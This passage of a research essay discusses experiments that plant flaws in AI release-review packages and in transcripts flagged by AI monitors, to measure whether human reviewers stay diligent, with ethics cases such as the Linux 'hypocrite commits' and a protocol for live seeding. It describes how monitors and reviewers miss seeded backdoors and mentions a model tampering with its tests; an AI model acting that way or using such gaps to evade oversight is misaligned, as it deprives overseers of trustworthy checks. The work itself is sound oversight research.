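| Students check a short document | Low: they have little expertise and no professional reputation at stake | High: there are plenty of students, and the organisers can easily vary the instructions | Low: 148 students for two hours each is about 300 hours |
| Paid experts review a shadow package | Medium: they have the right skills, but the work is outside their normal job | High: the organisers know the planted flaws and can assign people at random | High: 148 experts for three days each is 444 working days |
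| A real team reviews a shadow package | High, if the team treats it as ordinary work | Medium: a company has few teams, and colleagues talk | Very high per result: a review like the DeepMind one takes about four person-months |
| A real team reviews a live release | Highest | Low: nobody knows how many natural flaws there are, and each model is different | Little extra reviewing, but planted flaws could affect a real decision |

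Running the experiment in a live review would test the setting we want to know about. But companies that have pledged to use an external auditor may be unable to tell an internal team truthfully that nobody will check its work later. They could still vary whether the auditor sees the team's findings, or whether the auditor tells the team what it missed. They could also measure effort without planting problems for reviewers to find, by recording how many transcripts reviewers read and how many questions they ask.

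The number of questions a real team asks could also show whether it takes a shadow package seriously. METR asked more than two dozen questions about a real report, so an experienced team that asks only three about a shadow package is probably not treating it as real. One or two shadow reviews could reveal this, but would be far too few to show whether a later check changes the catch rate.

The paid expert panel seems the best compromise for the main experiment. Students are better for testing whether scoring hides loafing, because that test requires hundreds of people and less expertise. If the panel showed a clear loss, a company could then give its own team a few shadow packages to see whether the team skips the same kinds of work.

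### Testing the people behind AI monitors

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, are concerned that AI companies are handing more and more of their research, and the job of checking it, to AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), they propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in a company's everyday work. They want governments to know what share of these flaws gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

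Apollo has already planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who work behind those monitors. There are precedents in other fields, such as US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't.

The proposed measure would show how much gets past the whole system, which is worth knowing. It would say much less about whether the human reviewers were diligent. Suppose that people see only what the monitors pass on to them. If the monitors pass on a share a of the seeded flaws, and people catch a share h of those, the share that escapes is

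1 − ah.

If 60% of the flaws escape, the monitors could have sent half of all the flaws to human reviewers, who caught 80% of those, or sent 80% to reviewers, who caught only half. The company would need to report the two stages separately to show which happened.

At Anthropic, the overall figure might be almost useless for judging the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite company figures which imply that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software chooses which ones staff see, so a serious flaw should have a better than one-in-2,000 chance of reaching them, but the overall figure would still depend mostly on the software. To test the human reviewers, the company would have to put seeded flaws directly into the set of transcripts they read.

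A low catch rate among those transcripts still wouldn't prove a lack of diligence. The reviewers might be short of time or skill, or an AI summary might have left out the evidence. They might also trust the monitors too much, but the monitors are an earlier check, not a later one. To isolate the effect of expecting a later check, the company would have to randomly assign reviewers to be told either that a colleague will reread whatever they clear or that their decision is final.

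With seeded flaws in five of the 50 transcripts each week, it would take about three years to collect the 770 judgments needed to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, even if every judgment were independent. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would take 182 judgments, or about 36 weeks.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flaws in AI agents' proposals for major decisions and counting how often people override those proposals. The decisions could include whether to deploy a model, so this test would be closer to release review. It would have the same limitation, because an override rate doesn't show why people approved the other proposals.

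Tests like these probably overstate how much reviewers catch, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Making the tests permanent would reduce this problem, though planting flaws in live work carries its own risks. Reviewers who might get a planted flaw in any week would have a reason to be careful every week, so the measured catch rate would be closer to their normal one. But the company might then find that expecting a later check doesn't make reviewers less careful, because the constant testing had already removed that effect.

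## Ethics and safety of planting flaws in real reviews

Planting a false result in a real release package makes a company's safety evidence worse until the result is removed. Shadow packages avoid most of the harm, because no decision depends on them. Companies may still want to plant flaws in real work, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, since people may behave differently when the work is real. They first need to consider how this could affect the release decision, the reviewers and people outside the company who read the package.

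### A planted flaw that nobody removes

In January 2010, Slovak police hid plastic explosive in an unsuspecting airline passenger's luggage to test a sniffer dog. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, the dog's handler took out one batch, left for another job and forgot the second. The remaining 96 grams flew to Dublin. AP's *Slovak miscue lands traveler in jail as terrorist* reports that the Slovaks sent a telex warning, but it went to a baggage-handling company that didn't understand it. Three days after the flight, Irish police closed a busy junction, evacuated several apartment buildings and arrested the passenger, whom they released three hours later.

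A false statement in a safety report can do damage by itself, unlike the explosive, which was harmless without a detonator. Suppose the organisers delete six runs in which the model tampered with its tests. If reviewers miss the gap and nobody puts the runs back, the people who decide on the release will think the model is safer than it is.

Removing planted flaws one at a time is risky because the organisers may miss one. If they plant 20 flaws over a year, and each has a 1% chance of staying in by mistake, the chance that at least one stays is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It is safer to keep a sealed copy of the original package and restore the whole package from it.

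Even that doesn't fully undo the damage. A reviewer who rated a claim as well supported relied partly on false passages and has never seen the true ones. Somebody still has to review the true passages, and the reviewer has to reconsider the verdict.

The organisers could plant only flaws that make the model look more dangerous than it is. Such a flaw might delay a release, but it wouldn't help an unsafe model pass. But in real reviews, the most important flaws to catch are those that make a model look safer than it is, and reviewers may not be equally good at spotting both kinds.

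### Time taken from real flaws

Investigating planted flaws takes time away from looking for real ones. Suppose a reviewer has 10 days, and each of four planted flaws takes half a day to investigate and write up. That uses a fifth of the time. In the model of effort, losing that much time lowers a 70% catch rate to 62%. A study could therefore cause an 8-point loss in a real review, nearly as large as the 10-point loss it was designed to detect.

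The organisers can pay for two extra days, if the release date allows. They can also tell a reviewer that a flaw was planted as soon as the reviewer reports it, which saves the follow-up work. But the reviewer then knows that the package contains planted flaws, and may look for more.

### Reviewers deceived or judged on their scores

Planting a flaw in a live review package tends to draw the developer's staff into the deception. A reviewer who notices a gap in the run numbers will probably ask the developer about it, and someone there then has to lie, stall or reveal the test. Careful reviewers ask a lot of questions, so the organisers should expect this to happen.

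The scores could also harm careers, because a manager might judge a reviewer on too few planted flaws. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of such flaws has an 18% chance of catching one or none out of four. In 2005, GAO similarly warned that the results of covert tests at US airports could not by themselves measure an individual screener's performance.

Publishing an average score can also reveal individual scores. In a team of two, like the one that reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, any member who knew their own score could use the average to work out the other's.

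### False material outside the company

An outside auditor who unknowingly receives a seeded package might repeat the false result in a published review. The result could also end up in one of the safety reports that California and New York require from AI developers. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Lawyers would need to assess whether planting a false result that the company meant to correct would break either law, and a company would be unwise to assume that it wouldn't.

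The damage to trust could last longer than the error. Auditors depend on developers for facts they can't check, such as how many training environments Anthropic had failed to score. An auditor who had once received a deliberate falsehood would have good reason to doubt the developer's next answer. Outside reviewers should therefore get the original package unless they have agreed to take part in the test. That package must also exclude any notes the internal team made about planted flaws.

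### Why a final verdict needs a shadow package

In one condition of the experiment, reviewers hear that their verdict is final. In a live review, a company could make this true only by cancelling the outside audit, the board committee's review and every other later check on that model.

Cancelling the second review would remove a real safeguard. If two independent reviewers each catch 70% of flaws, cancelling the second review would raise the share that escapes from 9% to 30%. The remaining reviewer might be more careful knowing that no one will check after them, but they would have to catch 91% of flaws to make up for the loss. Even if the first reviewer had been slacking and caught only 50%, they would have to reach 85%.

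The company could lie to the reviewers and still run the audit, but the reviewers would find out when the auditor published. A disclosed lottery avoids the lie but is still dangerous, because the company must skip the later check nine times in ten to give reviewers a 90% chance that their decision is final. With a shadow package, the company can skip the later check without endangering anyone.

### The Linux "hypocrite commits"

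In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking them. Maintainers are the developers who check each proposed change, or patch. Wu and Lu found three places in the code where one more condition would create a security hole. For each, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that fixed a minor real bug but also added that condition. They sent the patches from anonymous Gmail accounts.

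Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, defended the experiment as safe. They wrote that they immediately pointed out the new bug whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. No faulty patch entered the kernel. They also argued that they had studied a process, not individual people, so they had not thought to consult an ethics board beforehand. The university's board later agreed that this wasn't research on humans. They apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

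The maintainers grew angrier in April 2021, when another faulty patch arrived from the same research group. The group said the patch came from a separate project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, believed the group was experimenting on maintainers again. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) quotes his reply that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". Kroah-Hartman prepared to reverse 190 earlier patches from the university and told maintainers to reject new ones by default. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, told Lu that the affair had created a new reluctance to accept small fixes from strangers.

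According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped recheck the University of Minnesota's patches. An experiment with three tiny patches led to a lot of work, even though the researchers said that 190 of the university's other patches had nothing to do with it and that they had submitted them in good faith.

The experiment also produced little evidence. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, found that maintainers had not accepted the three faulty patches, but that their reasons may have been unrelated to the bugs. The committee criticised the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It concluded that a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less dangerous. The same reasoning supports using shadow packages.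 Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

(The conference had its own trouble with staged review. One of the paper's four reviewers had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, and nobody took it further.)

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers apologised and explained that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the patches. Anyone who plants flaws faces this problem. But the Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to make full disclosure to the individual developers and get their explicit agreement. Under these rules, developers have consented to receive contributions made in good faith, not deliberately flawed ones. Release reviewers could likewise object that they agreed to read only packages submitted in good faith.

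### A peer-review trial that hid its purpose

Researchers can deceive reviewers without causing this sort of outrage. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor, that is, stay too close to their first scores after learning that those scores rested on a mistake. They recruited 108 people who had or were studying for a PhD, but told them the study was about animations and other new media in papers.

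Liu and colleagues had reviewers assess the same invented paper during a 30-minute video call. For half of them, the animated graph of the main result was frozen on its first frame, which made the result look weak. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and invited them to revise. Their average overall score rose from 5.5 out of 10 to 5.9, close to the 6.0 from reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring to the first scores, though they acknowledge that the trial may have been too small to detect it.

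An ethics board at Carnegie Mellon University approved the trial in advance. Participants received $20 and could leave at any time and still receive part of the money. At the end, the experimenters asked whether they had suspected any deception, then explained the true purpose and let them withhold their data. Nobody withdrew from the trial or withheld their data.

The trial deceived participants only briefly, used an invented paper, and involved no employer. It is therefore a good precedent for hiding a shadow-package study's purpose until the end, but a weak one for misleading people about a real model.

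### Laboratories and airports

In some jobs, planted test items are routine. US clinical laboratories must analyse samples sent by a testing programme. Staff can usually tell which samples these are, but only the programme knows the correct results. To discourage special treatment, US rules require the regular staff to test each sample as many times as they would a patient's, and forbid them to send it to another laboratory. A wrong result can't hurt a patient, because no one's treatment depends on the sample.

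Airport screeners get less warning. GAO reported in 2016 that US officials assess them by projecting fictional guns or explosives onto X-ray images of real bags. European Union rules adopted in 2015 forbid any hint that a false image is coming. Afterward, a message appears with the image, whether the screener caught or missed it. A message also appears if the screener raises an alarm when no image was planted, so the screener knows the threat may be real.

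In both cases, workers know that tests are part of the job, and the planted item doesn't get mixed up with real evidence. The airport image disappears once the screener clears the message, but a flaw planted in a release package might stay there for weeks while reviewers base arguments on it. Live seeding is easier to justify for the flagged transcripts that staff at AI companies read one by one, because a planted transcript can stand alone and the software can reveal it as soon as the reviewer has judged it.

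The European rules require the airport system to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Keeping these records helps an employer manage screeners, but it would be wrong in an experiment where researchers have promised to protect participants.

### What research-ethics rules require

US research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979. Under its principles, researchers should let people choose whether to take part, with information they understand and without pressure. The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted the Belmont principles to computing research. IEEE S&P's committee cited the Menlo Report on the need to consider people who aren't subjects of a study but could be affected by it. In a release review, these people would include the auditor, the board and the public.

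The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally funded research on people, sometimes allows deception. An ethics board can waive some or all of the usual consent if the risk to participants is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to participants afterward. Researchers would struggle to show that they need to plant flaws in live release reviews, since a shadow package could answer much of the same question.

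Consent is harder to get at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse a request from their manager. An outsider should ask them, and never tell the company who refused. In the discussion under LWN's report, one reader compared the Linux affair with the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. Another replied that senior managers authorise those tests and that employees probably accept them in their terms of employment. That may be enough for a security drill, but accepting a contract clause is very different from making the informed choice that the Belmont Report describes.

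Whether such a test counts as research depends on its purpose. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that plants five transcripts to find out whether its own rota works, and then fixes the rota, is doing quality improvement. Six companies that randomly assign reviewers to different instructions to learn how people respond to later checks are doing research. A private company that pays for its own study may have no legal duty to consult an ethics board in either case. But the same safeguards should apply to both, because a reviewer can lose a promotion over a bad score in either kind of test.

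### Asking for general consent in advance

One way to avoid the Minnesota researchers' problem is to ask reviewers at the start of the year whether they accept that some packages may contain planted flaws, without saying which. The Common Rule has a similar provision. It exempts certain brief, harmless studies from most of its requirements even if they mislead participants about their purpose, provided the participants agreed to this beforehand.

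General consent lets people refuse while keeping the timing secret, and it makes the eventual debriefing less of a shock. The main scientific objection is that suspicion makes reviewers more careful. That might matter less over a year than over an afternoon, but it wouldn't disappear.

Planting flaws could also be unsafe, because reviewers who learn that most of the serious flaws they find are planted may treat a real emergency as a drill. For example, if 10% of packages contain a serious planted flaw, 1% contain a serious real one, and reviewers are equally good at spotting both, ten of every 11 serious flaws they find will be planted. Airport screeners avoid this problem because they see immediately on screen whether a threat was planted, and release reviewers would need to find out just as quickly.

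Reviewers also can't consent for anyone else. Their agreement doesn't permit the company to mislead its auditor, and it wouldn't satisfy the Linux community's demand for full disclosure. General consent seems sufficient for hiding where the flaws are in a shadow package. A live review requires that consent too, but the company also needs to protect everyone who hasn't agreed. It shouldn't treat consent as permission to lie about who will review the package next, because the experiment works with true instructions.

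### A protocol for live reviews

A company that still wants to plant flaws in a live release review should first make a register that lists each flaw's location, the original text and the altered text. It should lodge a sealed, dated copy with somebody outside the company. The organisers can then use the register to find and remove the flaws, and the company can't later pass off a genuine error as a planted one. Once the organisers have sealed the register, they can't replace a flaw that turns out to be too easy to spot, so they have to pilot the flaws on other people beforehand.

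The register needs a key holder who does not write, review or approve the package, or manage anyone who does. The key holder must have the authority to halt the release, and a deputy who can step in. Reviewers can send the key holder any finding that looks urgent and learn within hours whether it was planted. But each answer reveals part of the register, and if one group asks more often than the other, this could bias the comparison.

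Before anyone decides on the release, the key holder restores the sealed original, and software compares it with the package that the decision-makers will receive. A second person could make the comparison instead, but might assume that the key holder had restored it correctly. Somebody then reviews the original passages that the flaws had replaced, and the reviewers confirm or change their verdicts. The auditor and the board see nothing until these steps are complete.

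This safeguard has the greatest drawbacks. It delays the release and makes it impossible to measure how many planted flaws the later stages would have caught. Reviewers who know they will get a chance to reconsider may also be less careful the first time, which is the behaviour the experiment is meant to isolate.

The organisers should report results only for groups of, say, 10 or more people. This rules out telling a manager what a particular reviewer missed, so the condition with individual feedback has to stay in shadow packages. The organisers also can't warn the company about a reviewer who missed everything, and a company that can't accept this shouldn't host the study.

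The organisers should debrief the reviewers, the report's authors and the staff who answered questions as soon as the last reviewer has finished, and before the release decision. They should explain what they planted and why, and let reviewers withdraw their data before deleting the list that links names to scores. The reviewers who did worst have the most reason to withdraw, and if they do, the results will make reviewers look more careful than they were. Reviewers of the next model will also hear about the planted flaws, so each round will be less of a surprise than the one before.

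Finally, the organisers have to write down in advance what would make them stop. They should restore the original immediately if a seeded copy goes to anyone outside the agreed group, if the company brings the release forward, or if reviewers fall so far behind that the real review suffers. If a planted flaw turns up after the removal check, they should halt the release decision and end the whole study. No manager should be able to overrule the key holder on these decisions.

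Stopping reviews reduces the amount of data, so the organisers should recruit extra reviewers, as they would to allow for dropouts, and report how many reviews they stopped in each condition.
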